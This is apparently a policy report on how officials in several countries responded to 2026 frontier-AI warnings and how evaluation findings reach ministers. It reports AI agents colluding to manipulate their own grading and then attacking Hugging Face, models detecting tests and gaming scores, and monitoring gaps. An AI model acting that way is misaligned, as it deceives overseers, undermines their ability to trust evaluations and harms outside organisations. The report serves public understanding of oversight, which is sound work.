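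Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, drew the most drastic conclusion. In a letter of 10 August, Sanders (2026) asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development. He quoted each company's written promise to stop development or delay its models if they became too dangerous to manage, and told them that "that moment is here". The argument is clever because it holds the companies to standards they chose. But those promises depend on particular thresholds, and Sanders did not show that any model had crossed one. As evidence, he cited the incidents, a report that AI had been used to create new viruses, and Ratcliffe's remark about nuclear weapons, which Ratcliffe had made while arguing for faster adoption.

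On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives spoke carefully to the press but admitted their fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable".

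Coxon's post added testimony about what his colleagues believe, but no new test result. He had just given up his job, which makes his testimony harder to dismiss as marketing or as an attempt to burden smaller rivals. His colleagues could still be sincere and mistaken, and the percentages do not come from a calculation that an outsider could check.

The political response was nevertheless broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who do not often press for AI rules, as Rozen reported on 10 September. That day Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat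 in the House, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. A safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was preparing with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Senate majority leader John Thune, also attracted new attention. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) cites sources who said it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

Some of these people used the warnings to press a view they already held. Hawley had held hearings on AI since 2023. Ted Lieu had already signed the Statement on AI Risk, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that he repeated his call for a compulsory "kill switch" after the resignation. The involvement of Cruz and Thune is better evidence that concern had spread, although their bill was under way before Coxon resigned.

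### Trump from September to November

Trump at first dismissed the warnings. When reporters asked him on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win the AI race, and he put its lead over China at about a year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. On 14 September he called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Later that month he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

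The word "hoax" implies that somebody is deceiving the public, which fits Sacks's account of a well-funded campaign better than it fits Coxon and Hubinger, who were warning about their own employer. Less than three months earlier, Trump's intelligence chief had compared the models to nuclear weapons, though he was referring to how people might use them.

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and Vance praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence"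 for AI of every kind, so the task force may be less concerned with extinction than its name suggests (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

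Between September and November, Trump went from dismissing the problem as a hoax to accepting that it needed to be managed. An official who wants money for model testing can now quote the president on "bad elements". But Trump still insisted on keeping the lead over China, which he gave as his reason for postponing the order in May, dismissing extinction in September and limiting guardrails in November. He also never took back his answer about extinction. "Bad elements" could mean cyberattacks, lost jobs or deepfakes, and a person can favour guardrails against these while thinking that human extinction is a fantasy.

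### Britain, the European Union and China

British ministers took the staff warnings more seriously, though they did not all accept the conclusion. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in late September that when people in the laboratories say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". He was concerned about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond what people ask of them. But he thought the "logical loops" needed to turn these into an existential question were "quite significant and severe", according to Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*. Narayan and Trump both doubted the extinction claim but drew different conclusions. Narayan thought the lesser risks were reason enough to strengthen defences, and he called testing "good but clearly insufficient". He did not say which step towards extinction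 he found implausible.

Burnham, who became prime minister in July, told the UN General Assembly in September that frontier laboratories were a "multiplier of risk", and offered Britain as an honest broker between competing national interests. On 30 November he went further. The AI Security Institute had written to him about AI companies' use of AI to build new models, and he had spent part of the weekend asking Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis how worried they were. He told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office published the same day:

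- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors.

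The first is about loss of control, and Burnham stated it as a principle that should hold whatever the odds. The second and third are about governments' dependence on companies for knowledge of the models. The last combines the benefits of AI and the prevention of misuse in one sentence, which makes it easy to sign but hard to enforce. None of them mentions extinction. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham also told the committee that the outlook was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist.

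Burnham pointed to a cyberattack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week. He said that investigations were continuing, but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. He ordered an inquiry and a review of every department's cyber defences. If the suspicion proves right, the attack is evidence of misuse and a good reason to spend money on security, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI systems might one day improve themselves beyond human control. Burnham's office used it mainly to justify the domestic measures, which is fair, but someone hearing both warnings in one session could easily take the attack as a first sign of the tipping point.

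The European Commission called for global rules on AI in the week of Coxon's resignation, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader. This was less of a change than it would have been in Washington, because Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had read out the extinction warning in 2023 and the EU already had its AI Act. European officials also shared Trump's worry about falling behind, and by early December an EU envoy was warning that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI.

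China and the United States had considered official talks on AI risks before their leaders met in May, according to Ramkumar and colleagues. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) argues that the White House and its allies were alone in wanting development to speed up without ground rules from governments, and that Trump's wish in September to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi. Trump estimated that China trails the United States by a year. A trailing country has something to gain from rules that slow the leader, so Xi's openness to them does not show that he fears the same dangers as Burnham. Xi's openness does weaken Trump's argument a little, because the case for racing assumes that China would not accept limits, and nobody can know that without negotiating.

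### Arguments, capabilities, incidents or voters

The order of events gives some idea of why these officials changed their positions, but the events came too close together for anyone to separate their effects cleanly.

A demonstrated capability had the clearest effect on official positions. Sunak's government had published warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2023, and Vance and Lutnick had shown little interest in such warnings in 2025. After Mythos, Vance, Bessent, Hassett and eventually Lutnick all acted or spoke differently within about two months. No one had yet reported a disaster caused by the model, but they said they feared what it could do. Their new concern was limited to the security of software, which the model could break into.

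The US government examined Anthropic's plans to widen access to Mythos more closely than OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5, as Kahn points out. Yet GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the AI Security Institute, so capability does not fully explain the government's response. Mythos came first, and Anthropic had called it too dangerous to release. The administration had also been feuding with Anthropic for months over the military use of its models.

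The incidents in testing mostly moved people who were already inclined to act. The lawmakers who wrote letters about them in August were Democrats and Sanders, an independent allied with them, and an opposition party has its own reasons to ask awkward questions. OpenAI disclosed one incident in July, but Hawley did not open an investigation into it until September, two days after Coxon resigned. The staff warnings therefore seem to have prompted action that the incidents alone had not. But the incidents may also have made the warnings more effective. More than 1,100 technology workers, including Amodei, had already signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on managing the pace of AI, and it drew less attention than Coxon's post, which had 175 million views by late September. By the time Coxon posted, members of Congress had spent the summer reading about models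 breaking into other companies.

Public opinion is harder to assess. The day after Trump postponed the order, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with existential risk, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government safety tests before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. More than 60 of Trump's own supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked him that week to have powerful models tested and approved. An advocacy group has a reason to choose questions that favour its position, but Kahn cites other polls showing that most Republicans fear AI's effects on jobs, education and children's mental health. The polls and the supporters' request did not outweigh the calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. The administration was more responsive to the public on data centres,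 which many people oppose near their homes. Officials planned to avoid the subject at the G20 meeting because it had become an election issue, and Kratsios told reporters that such projects were a "community decision".

Trump made his remark about guardrails at about the time of the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The two may not be connected. AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). About two weeks later, Trump was again speaking against robust regulation, this time to foreign leaders. The elections may have changed his tone towards voters without changing what he was prepared to accept.

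Arguments about extinction or loss of control had the least visible effect in Washington, where the people who acted on them in September had mostly accepted them already. The best counterexample is Burnham, who spoke about control of systems that did not yet exist and relied on a forecast that the institute itself called highly uncertain. Because the institute is a public body that tests the models and reports to his government, he did not have to choose between trusting the companies and dismissing them.

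## How officials learn what a new model can do, and what they miss

Ministers almost never watch anyone test a frontier model. What they know about one has usually reached them through several other people. The company that trained the model uses it internally and runs its own tests, then lets some outside or government testers try it. Those testers write a report, an adviser shortens it, and the minister hears a few sentences. Someone at each stage decides what to pass on, and usually leaves things out for ordinary reasons such as protecting trade secrets or saving a busy reader time. The minister is unlikely to notice, because a briefing rarely lists what its writers failed to find out.

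### What the company learns first

A company starts to learn what a new model can do when its own staff use it, and it alone decides when to tell anyone else. According to *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a summary of AISI's letter to Burnham on the German blog ai-monitor, laboratories now use their strongest models internally for months before a government tester gets access, and never release some of them. A government that examines models only shortly before release misses this period.

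OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which the company had released for limited internal use. OpenAI suspended access after the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. It then built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring. An official who had seen only the earlier test results would have had no reason to worry. The public learned of the failures because OpenAI chose to write about them.

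Sometimes the company does not know either. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated for five days to manipulate their own grading, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. According to ai-monitor's account of the letter, OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how more details of the agents' communication emerged over the following weeks. Anthropic has a similar problem of scale, with some 30,000 agents working at once on its internal platform. People read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that an automated monitor flagged there, so Anthropic could not have told officials what the rest contained, however frank it was.

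More information is lost when the company writes up its own findings. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of them. Anthropic's August 2026 report had a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but said the pace had not yet doubled. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would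 have been more informative.

The public sentence and the private ones are consistent, but a minister who read only the public one would probably have thought that Anthropic was safely below its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR published that opinion on 5 November, almost four months later, which was too late for the warning to be much use to a government.

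### What outside testers can find out

Outside testers work with whatever the company gives them. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access over the internet to the finished model and a variant called "railfree". It could also read the model's raw reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for the tools and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This was far more than a customer gets, but OpenAI chose what to provide, and its questionnaire answers were self-reported.

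METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. When a model tricks the scoring instead of doing the work, the tester has to decide whether to count the attempt as a success, count it as a failure or discard it, so the same behaviour can produce quite different figures. The cap that testers put on an agent's computing power can also affect the result. A minister will usually want a single figure, and an adviser who provides one has made a technical choice on the minister's behalf, perhaps without knowing it.

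Some models can also detect that they are being tested. According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 85% of AISI's test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, it can evidently do so whether or not it has detected the test. A failed break-in would prove little, because the model might be hiding its ability. Good behaviour during a test is also poor evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use, because the model may be behaving well only because it has detected the test. The 85% figure does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra behaved differently as a result, so AISI cannot assume that it behaved the same. AISI also reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

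Evaluators also have little time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a four-week assessment window. The US scheme for early access allows 30 days. That may be enough to run a prepared set of cyber or biology tasks, but it is less suited to finding failures like those of OpenAI's long-running model, which appeared in use after the prepared tests had missed them. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October AISI published guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models.

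Longer access helps only if there are people to use it. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AISI has more than 100 technical staff, whereas ABC News found that CAISI was a tiny division with no permanent leader. A government with a large technical staff can design new tests when a model does something unexpected, while one with only a few people may have to repeat the developer's tests or simply read the developer's report. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) found limits both in current testing systems and in how the United States governs emerging risks.

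### From the test report to the minister

Testers do not fully control what they may publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

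According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of an index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

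That range matters for policy because a speed-up of 1.1 times could pass unnoticed, while one of 2.9 times would fit almost three years of earlier progress into one. The redacted evidence might have helped an expert choose between them, though METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both METR and Anthropic very unsure. Without that evidence, a government adviser has to rely on METR's judgement or ignore the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a "naive extrapolation" could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates might be wrong.

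Summaries can also easily omit the caveats. According to ai-monitor's summary of AISI's letter, METR estimates that AI's help with research has made models improve about twice as fast. The summary omits the range and the roughly one-fifth of the acceleration that METR attributed to other causes.

Governments hold back information as well. Hiscott and colleagues report that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to publish it. There is a decent argument for secrecy, since a published list of dangerous tasks could guide an attacker or help a developer train its model to do well on those tests. But outside scientists then cannot tell which capabilities the government looks for, so they cannot point out even an obvious gap in the framework.

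Even when a government publishes its findings, someone has to shorten them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests of frontier models, and the UK government promised in a factsheet that it would inform policy decisions. In a press release about the report, the government announced that safeguards were improving, then wrote that "while every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass", the field was making "huge strides". Both claims may be accurate, but the press office put the vulnerability in a subordinate clause, and a minister deciding whether to trust those safeguards against a determined attacker needs to know about it.

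Few people can do this condensing well, because it takes knowledge of both the technology and government. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then the prime minister. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" kept Leung up at night. Having one person as both tester and adviser removes a stage at which meaning can be lost, but it also means that fewer people check whether the tester has overrated a result.

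The small supply of experts also causes problems when they change jobs. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop people from sharing commercially valuable information. She did not allege a leak, but the case shows why a minister might want to know who an adviser has worked for, or may work for next.

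Sometimes a head of government asks the companies directly. AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. Burnham also telephoned laboratory heads before speaking in November. Such conversations are fast and may reveal things that no published report contains, but the company chooses which facts to present, and no tester is there to question its account.

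### What Washington knew about Mythos

Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on the full capabilities of its Mythos model before the limited release in April 2026, according to the Miami Herald. An Anthropic official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company had also briefed the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the country's top cyber defence agency. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that by 16 April one of the company's founders had publicly confirmed that the administration knew about the model. Vance's call with chief executives that month also followed a White House briefing.

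Access was much more uneven. On 21 April Axios reported that more than 40 companies and organisations were testing Mythos and that some government agencies were using it, but that CISA had no access. The Treasury was trying to get the model so that it could look for flaws in its own software. Reports did not describe CISA's access as imminent until around June (Defense One, 2026). Meanwhile, technology leaders in federal agencies had complained privately that the Office of the National Cyber Director had not properly briefed them on how to use the model to scan for vulnerabilities.

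Anthropic said its model Mythos had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities, including some in web browsers and operating systems. Outsiders can verify such a claim one flaw at a time, because the people who maintain a program can confirm a flaw once somebody shows it to them. But to learn how often the model failed, how much help it had from experts, or what it could do with tools Anthropic had not tried, they need the model itself. AISI had tested it, so British ministers could get results from a public body as well as from the company. The US agencies that were using Mythos could at least try it on their own systems, but in April CISA, which helps to secure banks and power plants, had to rely on what others told it.

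The same dependence appeared at the state level. On 28 April, California's state cyber centre issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (California Cybersecurity Integration Center, 2026), which relays what "Anthropic indicates" about the model. The bulletin makes a minor error, dating the release to 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement. A reader could easily mistake the company's description for the state's own assessment because it appears on government letterhead.

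The briefings were probably good enough for their first use, warning banks and utilities to repair their software. If Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, those organizations would have done some extra security work. The briefings would be a much weaker basis for deciding who may use a model or whether a company may release it, because the company that supplies the facts then has a direct interest in the decision. Anthropic had described its product as dangerous and restricted it voluntarily, so officials had less reason to suspect that it was playing down the danger, but they cannot count on the next developer to do the same.

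### What AISI told Burnham

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November 2026, so the letter's information went from testers to him with almost nobody in between. The government published the full four-page letter the next day, which let anyone compare what Burnham had read with what he said. The letter contains AISI's own measurements, figures from companies, judgements about the present, and a forecast, and AISI is surer of some of these than others.

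| What the letter contains | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies now use AI to build their next models | Company accounts and METR's study | Stated as fact |
| The length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February in under five | AISI's research | A measurement |
| GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests in 85% of runs | AISI's tests | A measurement |
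| AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic | A company's estimate |
| An OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day early in the year | OpenAI | A company's estimate |
| Current safety techniques have "significant limitations" | AISI's judgement | Stated firmly |
| Self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" | AISI's judgement | Stated firmly |
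| Capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them | AISI's forecast | "Highly uncertain" |

The cyber figures come from *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Woollacott adds that the strongest models released since February are improving even faster. The Straits Times quotes the two judgements and the forecast, and the other figures come from ai-monitor.

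The company figures deserve the most caution. Anthropic based its 26% on ratings from its own models, according to its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Counting days of agent work measures how much work researchers delegate, but not whether that work is any good. OpenAI also says that agents complete almost half of several-hour research tasks without human help. Both companies have reasons to look advanced to investors, but they may also want to avoid alarming regulators, which would push the figures down. AISI can decide whether to cite such figures, but outsiders cannot easily reproduce them.

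AISI wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is a firm statement that evidence is missing, but a worried minister could easily take it as a prediction that the techniques will fail. When AISI wrote "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", its directors were stating a view they held while doubting their own ability to predict. A sceptical minister could wrongly take "highly uncertain" to mean "unlikely".

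Forecasts about control are uncertain because they depend on how fast AI progresses and how quickly safety research improves. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which appeared alongside the letter, explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Automated research could speed up progress, but there are also reasons progress could slow down. AISI's cyber measurements are relevant to the speed of progress because they show rapid gains in one skill, but they don't show whether safety research will keep up.

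Burnham read the whole hedged sentence aloud to the committee, keeping his advisers' doubt where a minister might have been expected to drop it. Some of that doubt was lost in the reporting. Woollacott's article opens with Burnham's warning that AI "could soon cause significant harm", but the sentence he read out does not include "soon". Legislators who saw only the headlines that week would have learned that the prime minister was worried, but not how unsure his own experts were.

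### Government testers and embedded evaluators

A government tester is the most direct remedy. It works for the minister, can ask what the minister needs to know, and has no product to sell. Without AISI's own tests, the November letter would have contained little beyond company figures and METR's estimate. But AISI depends on companies' voluntary commitments for access to their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. If AISI criticised a developer harshly, it might get the next model late or with fewer permissions. The November letter was blunt, so there is no obvious sign that this pressure has softened AISI's findings. A legal right of access would reduce the risk that it does.

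AISI also serves ministers better than it serves Parliament. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet the institute, and complained in a letter on 7 September that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. At about the same time, Onwurah was asking the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and how confident the government was in companies' own pre-deployment testing. Weeks after the attack, two committees that might have to examine the government's AI policy were still trying to establish basic facts.

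In late 2026 companies began to offer another remedy, letting independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have it, and Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It says evaluators with deep access can give the public reasoned conclusions instead.

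OpenAI followed in mid-November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A year earlier, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a way to confirm OpenAI's safety claims and protect against blind spots. Yet in June, METR still needed the company's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A right to redact is better than a requirement for approval, provided the evaluator may say what kind of material is missing. Delays could still do damage, because the company may already be using a stronger model by the time a finding appears.

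*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' legal standard of independence. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, whereas bank examiners get their powers from the law.

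The last objection is hard to answer. METR has since shown more independence than Gyges expected in September. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its autumn assessment but no payment, and it then published its view that the company might already have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please would probably have kept quiet. Although METR still has no power to stop a release, reviews may also improve what companies publish. In May METR (2026) released two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and the second covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

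It is too early to know how narrow the redactions will be. METR began its autumn assessment in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. The heavy cuts may therefore not be typical of later assessments.

Anthropic made those cuts because the material could help other developers, which is a good reason not to publish it but a weaker one for keeping it from a government. Ministers could ask for every embedded evaluation in full and have AISI or CAISI staff with security clearance read it. Officials would then see the evidence behind a conclusion like METR's, even if the public could not. Companies would have to trust those officials with some of their most valuable secrets, and Onwurah's questions about Clifford suggest why a rival of Anthropic might hesitate.

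## What surveys show about policymakers' knowledge and beliefs

A minister who already understands frontier models is harder to mislead with a short briefing. Many commentators assume that such ministers are rare. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026), recalled a senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook could survive if it was free, though that question was about advertising. He also asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies. It named one, who has a doctorate in computational biology, which is weak evidence that an MP knows what this autumn's models can do. Several organisations have surveyed policymakers more systematically, but they have mostly asked people to rate their own understanding or predict the future, which someone can do without knowing much about today's models.

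### Three kinds of knowledge

General AI literacy means knowing roughly how the technology works, how to use it sensibly and what legal and ethical problems it raises. Someone with this knowledge understands that a chatbot can invent sources and that staff should not paste confidential documents into it. These lessons go out of date slowly, so a course from last year is still useful.

Knowledge of current frontier capabilities is narrower, and a person can use ChatGPT every day without acquiring it. One example is knowing whether any existing model can find and exploit a flaw in an operating system without human help. Such questions have correct answers, at least where somebody has run the tests, but the answers go out of date within months.

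No one can yet check beliefs about the future, such as when AI will outperform experts or whether people will lose control of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, describes three rival views: that AI is mostly hype, that it may become superintelligent, and that it is a powerful but "normal" technology which institutions will absorb over decades. People can agree about most of the test results and still disagree about which view is right.

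An MP who claims to "understand AI" could mean any of these things, and most surveys don't ask which.

### The survey of US national security professionals

The most detailed survey comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 people answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and they include former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, said at its launch that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

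The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) invited 350 people through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to those who finished. Sixteen answered in an interview. The sample was not random, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. An official who thought AI overrated had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the May poll on safety testing, supported the work. IST had also said at the outset, in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, that AI "is advancing faster than our ability to govern it".

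The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. These were the main forecasts and judgements:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median best guess 2032; 80% expected them by 2035 |
| When will AI go from AGI to superintelligence? | Median 2038; twenty respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
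| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40% of respondents said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said less than 1% |
| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

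The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), stated that 33% of respondents expected loss of control within ten years. In the full results, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave. The answers clustered at both extremes, so relatively few respondents gave a probability near the median. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but a median of 33% does not support that. The press release also stated that 93% of the cybersecurity respondents favoured mandatory regulation. In the full results, 93% endorsed some form of standard, and only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

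The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. The press release describes the loss-of-control scenario as one with "no way to regain" control, which at its worst would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Yet most respondents put the chance of AI killing 10 million people by 2050 below 5%. Some may have expected a gradual loss of control without mass deaths, since 39% ranked humans ceding agency to AI among the top three threats to national security. Others may have imagined a single runaway program, which is much more likely than a worldwide takeover and much less serious. Both groups could have given the same percentage for loss of control.

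### Whether the risk exceeds what they would accept

IST's most quoted result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership, but only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both underlying questions. Of those 56, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 16% chose the same range and 39% chose a lower one. The 61% includes those who chose the same range, although someone who picked "1% to under 5%" both times might think that the risk is 1% and the limit should be 4%. The firmer finding is that about 25 people, less than a quarter of the full sample, thought the risk exceeded their own limit. It is still notable that so many people with careers in American security think this about a race their country is leading.

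Despite these judgements, respondents showed no clear preference for slowing down. Asked about balancing speed and safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Respondents ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat, with 72% placing it in their top three. An official with that priority may consider a slower American programme dangerous in itself.

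The survey opened about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili was sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the answers, but nobody has repeated the survey to find out by how much. Several respondents said their forecasts had shortened in recent months, so someone who answered in early May may have thought differently by the time the survey closed.

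### What the respondents said their colleagues lack

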